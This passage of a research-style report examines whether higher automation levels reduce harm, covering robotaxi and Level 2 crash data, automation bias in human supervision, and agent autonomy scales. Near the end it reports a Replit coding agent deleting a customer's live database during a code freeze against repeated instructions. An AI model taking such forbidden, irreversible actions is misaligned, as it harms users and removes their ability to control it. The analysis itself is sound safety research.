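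Both also count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. Most crashes involve more than one vehicle. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a robotaxi fleet's crashes per million miles with the first figure makes the fleet look much worse than it is.

### Level 2 in Nissan and BMW cars

No regulator or manufacturer publishes comparable mileage for Level 2, and researchers usually can't tell whether the system was on when a car crashed. The main studies therefore compare cars that have a Level 2 system with similar cars that don't.

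*Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024), another IIHS study, examined police-reported crashes in 17 states between 2013 and 2022. One part compared Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 with different combinations of features. Rogues with automatic emergency braking had 49% fewer rear-end crashes per mile on motorways than those with no front crash prevention. The reduction was 54% for Rogues that also had adaptive cruise control (Level 1) and 62% for those with ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's Level 2 system.

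This looks like a steady improvement with each level. Cicchino then repeated the analysis on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers would seldom use ProPILOT and where its lane centring works only when following another vehicle. If ProPILOT were preventing crashes, its advantage should have mostly disappeared on these roads. The table compares Rogues that have ProPILOT with Rogues that have only the relevant crash-avoidance feature, which is emergency braking for rear-end crashes and lane departure prevention for the rest.

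| Type of crash | Rate ratio on motorways (95% confidence interval) | Rate ratio on roads of 35 mph or less (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 0.74 (0.55–1.00) | 0.57 (0.41–0.80) |
| Lane departure | 0.75 (0.56–1.00) | 0.69 (0.51–0.93) |

The advantage was, if anything, larger on slow roads, so it probably came from something else about these cars or their owners, which is the kind of confounding described earlier. Better headlights may explain part of it. The difference in lane departures was greatest in the dark, and IIHS (2024) found from Nissan's marketing material that Rogues with ProPILOT were more likely to have better headlights. But those headlights cut single-vehicle crashes at night by only about 15%, so they can't explain all of the advantage. People who paid extra for the system may also have been more careful drivers.

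This argument has a gap because Cicchino's mileage figures covered all roads together. If owners with ProPILOT did more of their driving on motorways, the method would understate the system's benefit there and overstate it on slow roads, which would match the pattern she found. The system could therefore have a modest benefit that the data don't show.

The BMW results showed a smaller difference. Among 2013 to 2017 models, BMWs with the Level 2 system had 11% fewer lane-departure crashes on motorways than those with lane departure prevention alone, but the confidence interval ran from 32% fewer to 17% more. Cicchino did not analyse BMW's rear-end crashes because the cars with Level 2 also had better emergency braking.

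Insurance claims show a similar pattern. The Highway Loss Data Institute, which is affiliated with IIHS, found that emergency braking and collision warning reduced claims for damage to other people's vehicles by 8% in the Rogue and 13% in BMWs. With adaptive cruise control added, the BMW reduction was 25%, though the better braking may account for that. Adding the Level 2 system did not reduce claims significantly further in either make. Claims data include many car-park bumps, so they would tend to hide any effect on motorways.

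Studies of other manufacturers, which Cicchino reviews, reached similar conclusions. A comparison of General Motors cars with and without Super Cruise found no meaningful difference in the relevant motorway crashes. For Tesla, Goodall adjusted the company's published crash rates for the amount of motorway driving and concluded that the rates with and without Autopilot were closer than Tesla had reported. This adjustment matters because interstate highways accounted for 26% of US miles driven in 2021 but only 10% of crashes, so a system that did nothing but was used only on interstates would seem to cut crashes by about two-thirds.

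Level 2 systems also have few chances to prevent crashes, because rear-end and unintended lane-departure crashes on interstates made up only 6% of police-reported crashes in 2021, and drivers leave the systems off much of the time. These studies cover early designs. Newer systems may do better, or they may do worse if drivers trust them too much and stop watching the road.

### Missing levels and missing mileage

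There is little crash data on Level 3 vehicles. Only four of the 1,493 crashes that Wiacek analysed involved them, and all four vehicles were prototypes. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), vehicles with Level 3 systems are very rare and Level 5 vehicles do not exist. NHTSA's public data also records Levels 3 to 5 as a single type of automation, so a future rise in Level 3 crashes could be hidden by the much larger number of robotaxi crashes.

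According to IIHS, Waymo is the only company that volunteers its driverless miles, so outsiders can't calculate Level 4 crash rates for any other company. This includes Tesla, which began its robotaxi service in 2025, after the period that Teoh and colleagues studied. Basenor's *Tesla ADAS Crash Reports Hit Record Highs*, a post by a seller of car accessories, reports that Tesla now releases its descriptions of ADS crashes but still withholds those for its supervised systems. Descriptions help in judging how serious a crash was and who caused it, but calculating a crash rate requires mileage. There is also disagreement about which level some of Tesla's systems belong to.

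In April 2026 IIHS (2026) wrote to NHTSA with proposals for fixing the data. The most important was that every company should report its mileage each month by location. IIHS also asked NHTSA to:

- record the exact SAE level in use immediately before impact, instead of any use within 30 seconds
- keep one up-to-date record per crash
- stop companies from blacking out whole descriptions
- code damage and injuries in the same way as other crash databases
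- distinguish between a remote worker who drives the car and one who only advises it

With these changes, researchers could download the data and calculate rates directly. Currently, someone has to read every description, which Teoh and colleagues consider unsustainable as fleets grow.

NHTSA decided in May 2026 to keep the order unchanged. It described the order as an early-warning mechanism for safety defects and said collecting mileage would change the order's focus and add to the burden on companies. The agency can still ask for mileage or the exact level when it investigates a particular crash. That may be enough to find a faulty braking system, but it leaves the public unable to compare levels or companies. NHTSA also plans to make the order a permanent regulation, which would give IIHS and others another chance to argue for collecting mileage.

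### Comparing Level 2 with Level 4

The Waymo and Level 2 studies use different baselines, so the difference between their results doesn't measure the benefit of moving up two levels. The Waymo study compares its cars with all drivers in the city, including those in old cars without emergency braking. Cicchino compares Level 2 cars with nearly identical cars, most of which have automatic emergency braking. A recent Level 2 car might also have a crash rate well below the city average, for reasons unrelated to its Level 2 system.

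Even so, neither comparison found more crashes with the higher level of automation. This is evidence against treating higher levels as more dangerous. The levels also don't account for emergency braking. Because it acts only for a moment, a car that has it and no other automation is still Level 0, the same as a car without it. Yet in Cicchino's study, Rogues with emergency braking had about half as many rear-end crashes on motorways as those without it, a larger and better-supported difference than any between Levels 0, 1 and 2.

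The crash rate covers only Waymo's cars, so it does not show that Level 4 cars in general are safe. In 2018 a Level 4 test vehicle run by Uber struck and killed a pedestrian. In 2023 a driverless car run by Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road that October.

Teoh and colleagues judged 32 crashes of Cruise's driverless cars in San Francisco in 2022 and 2023 to be police-reportable. With that many crashes, Cruise would have needed to drive about 12 million driverless miles there to match the human crash rate in the area. That is nearly five times as many as Waymo had driven in the city by the end of 2023. The comparison can't be completed without Cruise's mileage, but it is quite possible that Cruise was crashing more often than human drivers while Waymo, also a Level 4 service, was crashing less often on the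 same streets.

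## Do driving conditions predict crashes better than the level does?

Nobody can yet say whether driving conditions predict crashes better than automation level does, because no public dataset records mileage by both. Conditions strongly affect human drivers' crash rates, which differ several-fold between cities and between hours of the day. Waymo's crash rates vary less from city to city.

### Results by city

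Waymo's driverless cars are all Level 4 and belong to one fleet, so comparing cities holds the level fixed while streets and traffic vary. Teoh and colleagues found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes overall than for human drivers, and they also give results for four cities. The intervals below treat Waymo's crashes as a Poisson count, the usual model for rare, independent events, and treat the human rate as exact.

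| City | Waymo crashes | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% fewer (66% to 84% fewer) |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% fewer (37% to 89% fewer) |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% fewer (4% to 58% fewer) |
| Austin | 2 | 0.555 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% more (87% fewer to 274% more) |

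The Austin difference is 3% in the study's text and 4% in the IIHS press release, but Waymo had only two crashes there, too few for either figure to mean much. At the human rate of 3.48 crashes per million miles, 555,000 miles would produce 1.93 crashes. One crash would have put Waymo 48% below the human rate, and three would have put it 55% above. The exact 95% interval for a count of two is 0.24 to 7.22, so Waymo's underlying rate in Austin could be from 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles. Even if its cars were as safe there as in the other three cities, they would have had about a 15% chance of two or more crashes.

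The San Francisco figure is based on more data, but most of the drop from 76% to 35% comes from the lower human crash rate there. The human rate was about half what it was in Phoenix, while Waymo's own rate was about 40% higher. The human rate may be lower partly because California's damage threshold for police reports was $1,000, compared with $300 in Arizona. The San Francisco benchmark also includes Oakland and other surrounding areas where Waymo's driverless cars generally did not operate.

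The cities rank in a different order in Waymo's published figures, which run to June 2026. These figures use Waymo's location-weighted benchmark and count only crashes with injuries.

| City | Waymo, injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% fewer |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% fewer |
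| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% fewer |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% fewer |

Waymo's advantage over human drivers is now largest in San Francisco, where it was previously among the smallest. Austin no longer stands out after 21 million miles of driving. The human benchmark varies between cities by a factor of 3.4, but Waymo's crash rate varies by only 1.7.

Waymo's cars have nearly the same injury rate in Los Angeles and Atlanta, so someone crossing the road faces a similar risk per robotaxi mile in both cities. But replacing human drivers with robotaxis would prevent far more injuries per mile in Atlanta, where the gap between the two is larger because human drivers have a much higher injury rate.

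Insurers face a version of this problem when a robotaxi service enters a new city. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, fitted a statistical model to 648 Waymo crashes in four metropolitan areas over about 116 million miles. The model gave each city's own record a weight between 0.12 and 0.46, where 1 would mean ignoring the other cities. The best forecast therefore relied mostly on the pooled record, even in cities where Waymo already operates.

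### Time of day, light and speed

Human drivers' crash rates vary about as much by time of day as by city. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo combined crash records with detailed traffic data for four counties (*Do time of day and day of week matter*). Between midnight and 4 a.m., human crash rates on surface streets were 2.0 to 4.8 times higher than average on weekdays and 2.7 to 6.2 times higher at weekends.

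Waymo's cars do a larger share of their driving late at night and in dense areas than people do. According to Scanlon and colleagues, human drivers would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the average if they drove in the same mix of places and times. Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes than that adjusted benchmark over 127 million miles.

An 82% reduction is a five- to sixfold difference, about the same size as the largest night-time effect. But drunk and tired drivers probably account for part of the night-time increase, and that part wouldn't apply when software is driving. A condition that predicts crashes well at one level of automation may therefore predict them poorly at another.

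Conditions also affect severity. Among the Level 4 crashes that Teoh and colleagues reviewed, 18% of those on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less were serious enough that a person might have reported them to the police. The share was 29% at limits of 30 to 45 mph and 44% at higher limits, although the last figure is based on only 16 crashes.

The study also found that 41% of Waymo's police-reportable crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% for human drivers. Without data on how many miles each group drove in the dark, we can't conclude that Waymo's cars see badly at night.

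### Crash types and turning

Wiacek's NHTSA review of 1,493 ADS crashes also sorts them by type. Of the 1,437 that involved cars and other light vehicles, 31% were rear-end crashes, 21% were sideswipes or angled impacts between vehicles going the same way, and 20% were mostly backing crashes. Crashes in which one vehicle turned across or into another's path made up only 5%.

In most of these collisions, another driver hit the automated vehicle. Other drivers struck it in 94% of same-direction sideswipes, and they backed into it 191 times, while it backed into another vehicle ten times. Driverless cars were stationary in 78% of the cases where another vehicle hit them from behind. These figures can't show which manoeuvres are risky, because nobody has published how many turns or lane changes the cars made.

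An earlier study had identified turning and poor light as weaknesses. *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) compared 548 ADS crashes in California with human crashes, matching five human crashes to each automated one by location, road type, day of the week and time of day. The odds ratio was 5.25 for dawn or dusk (95% confidence interval 2.55 to 10.79) and 1.99 for turning (1.42 to 2.78). For rain it was 0.34, which favours the automated cars.

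Every event in the analysis was a crash, so these ratios compare the mix of crashes, not the chance of having one, although the paper sometimes describes them as risks. Suppose that over the same distance people have 95 crashes in daylight and five at dusk, while automated cars have 19 and five. The two groups are equally dangerous at dusk, yet the odds ratio for dusk is (5/19) ÷ (5/95) = 5, only because the automated cars do better in daylight. Abdel-Aty and Ding explain that exposure was too unequal for a direct comparison.

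Later work suggests the opposite about turning. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-reported crashes. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless cars as for human-driven ones. Jang considers the two studies too different to compare directly, so this result does not refute the earlier one. Jang's result also depends on using a language model to interpret crash descriptions. When Jang reweighted the human crashes to better reflect the places where robotaxis drive, a check that did not use the model no longer confirmed the difference.

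Waymo's crash rates are better evidence because they account for mileage. The company reports 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, 96% fewer than the 404 expected from the human benchmark. For front-to-rear crashes the reduction is only 48%, from 169 expected to 88. Intersections are therefore not a weak point for Waymo, although they may have been for the mix of test vehicles and early robotaxis in Abdel-Aty and Ding's data, which ended in 2023.

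### Enforcing operating limits

Driving conditions are useful for classifying a system only if the system stays within them. A robotaxi's operator decides where it may go, and no driver is on board to overrule that decision. Drivers can use some Level 2 systems on roads the manufacturer did not design them for, so two such systems with the same stated operational design domain may be used in very different places.

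The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't make regulations, has recommended tighter limits since a fatal 2016 crash in Florida. Its page *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems* listed these recommendations as open in April 2026.

| Number | Addressed to | Request |
|---|---|---|
| H-17-38 | NHTSA | Develop a way to verify that Level 2 systems have safeguards restricting them to the conditions for which they were designed |
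| H-17-41 | Six manufacturers, including Tesla, BMW and Nissan | Build in those safeguards |
| H-20-2 | NHTSA | Evaluate whether Tesla's Autopilot poses an unreasonable risk, including through use outside its operational design domain |
| H-26-1 | US Department of Transportation | Issue guidelines for partial automation, including maximum speeds based on what a system can handle |

NHTSA closed an investigation of Autopilot in April 2024, after Tesla had recalled the software to strengthen its warnings to drivers. NTSB rates NHTSA's response to recommendation H-20-2 as acceptable but has not closed the recommendation.

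### Motorways and new cities

A boundary on a map can't exclude every unsuitable condition. After Waymo extended its driverless service to motorways, some cars drove past signs closing a slip road and into construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). In June 2026 the company recalled more than 3,800 robotaxis after at least 13 such entries (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026, *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis*). It also paused its motorway service (Miller, 2026, *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*). By the end of July Waymo had updated the software and was about to return to motorways in the Bay Area (Barmann, 2026, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*).

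The 13 entries record hazards, not crashes, so they don't show that Waymo's cars crash more on motorways. Waymo's published comparison still covers only surface streets, because the company has driven too few motorway miles for a statistical test. Its low crash rate has also held in Austin and Atlanta, but nobody outside the company can yet check whether it holds on motorways.

Tesla's supervised Full Self-Driving, a Level 2 system, works both on and off motorways, so it could in principle show how much conditions matter at that level, but the available figures are poor. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company, counts 536 motorway crashes with an airbag deployment in NHTSA's reports for January to September 2026, and 414 on other roads. Other roads had 44% of these crashes, and their share of Tesla's reported mileage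 had risen from 36% to 42% over the previous year, which would suggest a somewhat higher crash rate off the motorway. However, the crash counts appear to cover all of Tesla's driver-assistance systems and the mileage only Full Self-Driving, so the two can't be reliably combined.

### What a fair comparison would need

Evidence on Level 2 comes mainly from motorways and evidence on Level 4 mainly from city streets, so a difference in crashes between the levels could come from the level or from the road. Direct standardisation can't separate these effects because the existing studies of the two levels cover so few of the same driving conditions.

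*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) describes a checklist for retrospective crash studies, which should match crash outcomes to mileage and account for geography, road type, operating conditions and operational design domain. Comparing level with conditions would also require companies to publish mileage for each level with the automation switched on, divided by road type and time of day. The data would need to cover several companies at each level, or a difference between Tesla and Waymo could be mistaken for a difference between Levels 2 and 4.

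The amount of driving required is large but feasible. If human drivers have about four crashes per million miles, a study needs roughly 20 million automated miles to have an 80% chance of detecting a 30% reduction in crashes per mile. Comparing two levels on two types of road, by day and by night, gives eight combinations, which would require about 160 million miles in total. Motorways would need more because they have fewer crashes per mile. Waymo alone has driven 271 million driverless miles, but almost all at one level and on one type of road.

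## Why does a supervising human not reliably prevent harm?

A supervisor prevents harm only by noticing a failure and correcting it in time, and both become harder as automation improves. A system that rarely fails gives its supervisor little practice and little reason to keep watching, so the supervisor catches a smaller share of the remaining failures. This may be one reason studies of Level 2 cars have found no clear safety benefit from the automation.

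### How better automation weakens supervision

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described the problem in process industries such as power generation, with examples from aircraft. Designers automate what they can and leave people to watch the system and take over when it fails. Several things then go wrong:

- Operators' skills fade without use, so an expert who has only watched for years may handle the controls like a beginner.
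- Operators lose track of what the process is doing. Those who ran plants by hand would arrive up to half an hour early to get a feel for it, but an operator who takes over in an emergency has no time for this.
- Attention lapses. Even a highly motivated person can't watch a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.
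- The automation can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control.

Takeovers also tend to happen when something unusual is wrong, which is when the operator needs more skill than average.

**Automation bias** is people's tendency to rely too much on automated output. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the system did not flag. People are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot to think about, according to a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026).

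Suppose an insurer uses a language model to decide 1 million claims a year and has staff review every decision. It then buys a model that makes a tenth as many mistakes.

| Situation | Wrong decisions | Share that reviewers miss | Wrong decisions that reach customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10,000 | 10% | 1,000 |
| New model, reviewers as alert as before | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| New model, reviewers less alert | 1,000 | 60% | 600 |

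A reviewer who checks 50 claims a day would see a mistake every two working days with the old model, but only about once a month with the new one. If reviewers become less alert as a result, a 90% cut in mistakes produces only a 40% cut in harm.

Harm can even rise, as it did when the company with the coding agent relaxed its reviews. If the insurer's original reviewers had missed only 5% of wrong decisions, 500 would have reached customers under the old model, and the switch would have raised the total to 600. Relaxed review can therefore add the most harm where supervisors had been catching the most errors.

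### Experiments on the degree of automation

In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed describing automation by type as well as level. *What to Automate* (2013) defines the type as the part of human information processing that the automation supports, and the level as how control is divided between person and machine. The four types, or stages, are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In a hospital, automation at these stages could flag abnormal symptoms, suggest a diagnosis, recommend a treatment and run an infusion pump. The level can differ between stages, so a doctor might choose the treatment after a fully automated diagnosis.

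Onnasch and colleagues used this scheme in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. A system has a higher degree of automation if it does more within a stage or covers later stages. For each experiment, they calculated Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order).

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau with degree of automation |
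|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rate it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

People with more automation did better while it worked and worse after it failed. The workload result narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance.

The trade-off was stronger in six experiments in which the automation went from analysing information to choosing or taking actions. The average correlation (tau) between the degree of automation and performance was +0.68 in normal operation and −0.90 after a breakdown, although the second figure appears to come from only two of the six experiments. Onnasch and colleagues concluded that people should keep some part in choosing actions if they may have to take over. They found no threshold below which automation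 improved normal performance without worsening performance after a breakdown.

These figures show how consistently performance changed, not by how much, so they don't provide the missing percentages in the insurance example. Most participants were students. The failures were also complete breakdowns, which are easier to notice than a plausible wrong answer.

In a reply to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experiments on simpler tasks can predict performance in complex workplaces at all. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that nobody can deduce from such experiments. This is a good reason not to forecast a particular plant's accident rate from its level of automation. The basic mechanism is still plausible in complex workplaces, since operators there also lose skills they don't use.

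### Supervising a car

Two fatal crashes in 2024 show that a driver's attention can lapse even when a camera monitors it (NTSB, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode*, 2026). In each, a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system, hit a stationary car at night at more than 70 mph. Investigators found no record of braking or steering by either the driver or the system before impact. The two crashes killed three people in the other cars.

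In the San Antonio crash, the driver spent four of the last five seconds looking at the car's central screen, during which the Ford travelled about 130 metres. The driver also glanced at the road three times, for no more than 0.4 seconds each. BlueCruise first warns drivers after they have looked away for five continuous seconds. Each glance restarted the count, so the system classed the driver as attentive.

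The driver was also the main safeguard against this hazard. Ford had designed the cruise control so that, above 65 mph, it would not slow for vehicles its sensors had never detected moving, because false alarms could cause sudden braking. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current emergency braking systems to react in such conditions either. The owner's manual did not mention the 65 mph limit.

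The Philadelphia crash is weaker evidence about automation because the driver was impaired by alcohol and driving 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. She was probably also using her phone, and Ford's camera system could not distinguish a driver looking at the road from one looking at a phone held in the same line of sight. Neither crash shows how often supervision fails, because the NTSB investigates few crashes and selects serious ones.

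IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) included the same Ford model. IIHS tested 14 Level 2 systems for safeguards against inattention and misuse, and rated one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. In January 2026, IIHS's *Partial automation safeguards* still listed only these 14 systems.

IIHS expects a system to give two kinds of alert, such as a sound and a visual warning, within 10 seconds of detecting that a driver has stopped paying attention. Within 20 seconds, it should add a third kind or begin an emergency slowdown. Seven of the 14 systems tested did not give even two kinds of alert within 15 seconds. None passed all the driver monitoring tests, which included covering the camera and having the driver hold a phone-sized block.

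BlueCruise scored "acceptable" for driver monitoring, the highest score any system received, and "good" for attention reminders. Its overall rating was still poor, and it scored poorly for letting drivers use it without proven safety features such as emergency braking. The system that failed to respond to the glances in San Antonio therefore had some of the best monitoring on the market. The ratings assess design features and don't show whether better-rated systems crash less.

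Research on drivers' attention is less consistent than these cases suggest. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that some earlier studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more with partial automation switched on, but others did not. Earlier findings on mental workload also conflicted.

### Reviewing decisions about people

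Someone who reviews an algorithm's advice usually has more time than a driver, but may still accept a wrong answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples with and without AI advice. In 67 of 560 assessments with AI, they switched from their first judgement of whether the figure was above or below 25% to the AI's. These changes corrected 29 errors and introduced 38.

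The paper reports an automation bias rate of about 7% (38 of 560 assessments). But the 560 include cases in which the AI was right or agreed with the expert, so experts must have given way more than 7% of the time when wrong advice contradicted their correct judgement. Time pressure did not change how often this happened, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

Automation bias also depends on who does the reviewing. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four that did not all used experts on tasks that resembled their real work. Of the nine that did, three also used experts on such tasks and found much weaker bias than the rest, while five recruited online workers, who had no stake in the task and good reason to finish quickly. Laboratory results may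 therefore exaggerate how often professionals defer to an algorithm.

Feedback on whether the AI was right seems to matter too. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people to discuss reasoning questions with a language model and then answer again. Some people got a model that always argued for the right answer, and others got one that always argued for the wrong answer. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, the accurate model persuaded them 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people had not learned whether to trust their model.

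Participants also began with high trust in the models and lowered it only after seeing evidence of mistakes. The questions were deliberately hard. In a preliminary test, students choosing between two options answered only 47% correctly, so the participants had little knowledge to help them catch an error. A specialist might do better, but many real reviewers never learn whether a decision was right. For example, an official who follows advice to refuse someone a loan won't find out whether that person would have repaid it.

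Governments often rely on this kind of review. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms. Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, citing evidence that includes studies of police and judges. He also argues that the policies make flawed tools seem legitimate. An agency can answer criticism of an algorithm by pointing to the person who makes the final decision, and both the agency and the vendor can then avoid responsibility for harm.

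Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public reviews the plan. His claim about legitimacy is harder to test than his claim about performance, because it depends on whether agencies would have rejected the tools if no oversight rule existed. The performance evidence alone shows that requiring a reviewer doesn't guarantee a useful review.

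### What good supervision requires

Much of this evidence comes from poorly designed supervision, and better designs may work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result, and designers can influence all of these.

Supervisors need enough time to act. Bainbridge argues that a process that can fail within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build it if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. Given several minutes, a person may be able to work out what has happened and shut the process down. Reviewers also need the authority to reject a decision and enough time for each case. In *Green*, Hindi (2025) reports Green's comments that human overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule.

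Displays and training can also help. Bainbridge recommends alarms for rare events, displays of the values a process should have, and automatic systems that fail obviously. Operators could also run the process by hand for a short period each shift or practise on a simulator. Training reduces the savings from automation, and Bainbridge adds that operators of the most reliable systems may need the most of it, because they experience so few failures in normal work.

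*Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that people rely less uncritically on AI advice if they make their own decision before seeing it. This is only a partial solution, since the pathology experts changed 38 correct judgements they had already made. Explanations help when checking an answer is easier than solving the problem from scratch, but otherwise they can increase over-reliance.

Carmakers already have some of the tools they need. In IIHS's tests, Lexus Teammate warned an inattentive driver after four seconds and began an emergency slowdown after 16. In each category, at least one system did well, and IIHS expected that software updates could fix some of the others. NTSB has asked Ford to detect repeated short glances away from the road and to distinguish a driver looking at the road from one looking at a phone in the same line of sight. Shepardson reported that Ford promised to give the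 recommendations "serious consideration".

These measures should make supervisors more effective, but the studies mostly record attention, performance or deference to advice, so they don't show how many injuries good supervision would prevent.

A level that names the human's role leaves out how well the person can perform it. For example, IIHS rated one of the Lexus LS's two Level 2 systems acceptable and the other poor. In the insurance example, reviewers have the same role whether they miss 10% of mistakes or 60%, yet six times as many wrong decisions reach customers in the second case. To forecast harm, we would need to know the share of failures that supervisors catch. That share could be close to zero if a company appoints a reviewer in name only, or if the user of a coding agent approves its actions automatically.

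## Do more autonomous software agents cause more harm?

Nobody has shown whether more autonomous software agents cause more harm for the same amount of use, because no public source records how many tasks agents perform at each level of autonomy. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) argues that risks to people grow as users hand over more control. In a registry of agent incidents, 54% of the records for fully autonomous agents involve real harm, compared with 8% for assistants, but most of that gap reflects how the events became public. There is better evidence that autonomy changes the kind of harm. People have less time to stop an agent that works alone, and they may be unable to undo what it did.

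### Scales of agent autonomy

Feng and colleagues describe one agent at all five levels of their scale to show that developers can choose the user's role. At every level, the agent has the same model, tools and computer, and the user makes the same request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does with the request | Example product |
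|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests searches and summarises reports while the user plans and runs the research | Microsoft Copilot |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan for the user to edit, then does some of the tasks, which the user can take back at any time | OpenAI's Operator |
| 3 | Consultant | Does most of the work and asks for the user's preferences and expertise along the way | Replit Agent |
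| 4 | Approver | Works alone unless it gets stuck, needs a password or reaches a step that requires approval | Devin |
| 5 | Observer | Delivers a finished report, while the user can only read the logs or switch it off | The AI Scientist |

The placements reflect what these products could do in June 2025.

The OECD (2021) uses a simpler, four-level scale. A system with no action autonomy only supports a person's decision. With low autonomy it acts if a person agrees, with medium autonomy it acts unless a person objects, and with high autonomy it acts without human involvement. In a worked example, the OECD (2022) rated a bank's credit-scoring system as medium. The bank could lower that rating to low without changing the model by requiring an employee to confirm each decision.

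Users can also change how much autonomy an agent has. By default, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks the user to approve each action, but the user can turn on automatic approval. Knowing the model, or even the product, is therefore not enough to determine how much autonomy an agent has at a given time.

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) tried to score an agent's autonomy by reading its code, which is cheaper and safer than running it. They rate five attributes as lower, middle or higher. The actions the agent can take and the environment it can reach determine its possible impact. The other three attributes concern oversight: whether interactions between agents follow a fixed path, whether the agent consults its user, and how easily people can see what it is doing.

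Three researchers scored ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source toolkit for agents. One application, AutoTx, never consults its user, so it ranks as more autonomous on a scale of human roles than GPT-Academic, which always does. But GPT-Academic could do more damage in a single step, because it can run any code and has access to both the internet and the computer it runs on, while AutoTx can use only preset tools in a protected environment.

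The researchers agreed fairly well about the human's role (0.65, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) but poorly about the actions an agent could take (0.30). Developers can add their own tools to an application, so its powers are hard to judge from the code. The researchers also can't tell from the code whether a user reads each approval request or just clicks through.

### The Agent Incident Registry

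*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 publicly disclosed events involving AI agents from 2022 to September 2026. It includes weaknesses that researchers demonstrated as well as real harm, and it marks an event as real harm only if a real person or organisation suffered the consequences.

Replit's coding agent builds software from written requests. In one recorded incident, in July 2025, it deleted a customer's live database during a code freeze. The customer, a company founder, had repeatedly told it not to make changes and learned of the deletion only afterward.

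Kumar and colleagues classify agents by what they did during the event, not by what their makers advertise. An assistant acts within an exchange that the user started, and an approval-gated agent needs a person to confirm consequential actions. They class the Replit agent as semi-autonomous because it ran several consequential commands without approval for each one, but did so within a task that its user had delegated. A fully autonomous agent, such as a bot that chooses and posts text by itself, keeps acting with nobody checking at the time.

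The main analysis covers 336 records in which a generative AI system itself took the action. Real harm occurred in 81 of them. The table shows the number of records with real harm out of the total, by how the event became known.

| How the event surfaced | Weight | Assistant | Approval-gated | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the field | 110 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 24 of 35 | 17 of 17 |
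| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 1 | 16 of 17 | 13 of 16 |
| Flaw reported to the vendor | 199 | 1 of 57 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 74 | 1 of 20 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 0 of 19 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 43 | 1 of 6 |
| **Raw share with real harm** | | **8%** | **8%** | **24%** | **54%** |
| **Standardised share** | | **35%** | **41%** | **33%** | **43%** |

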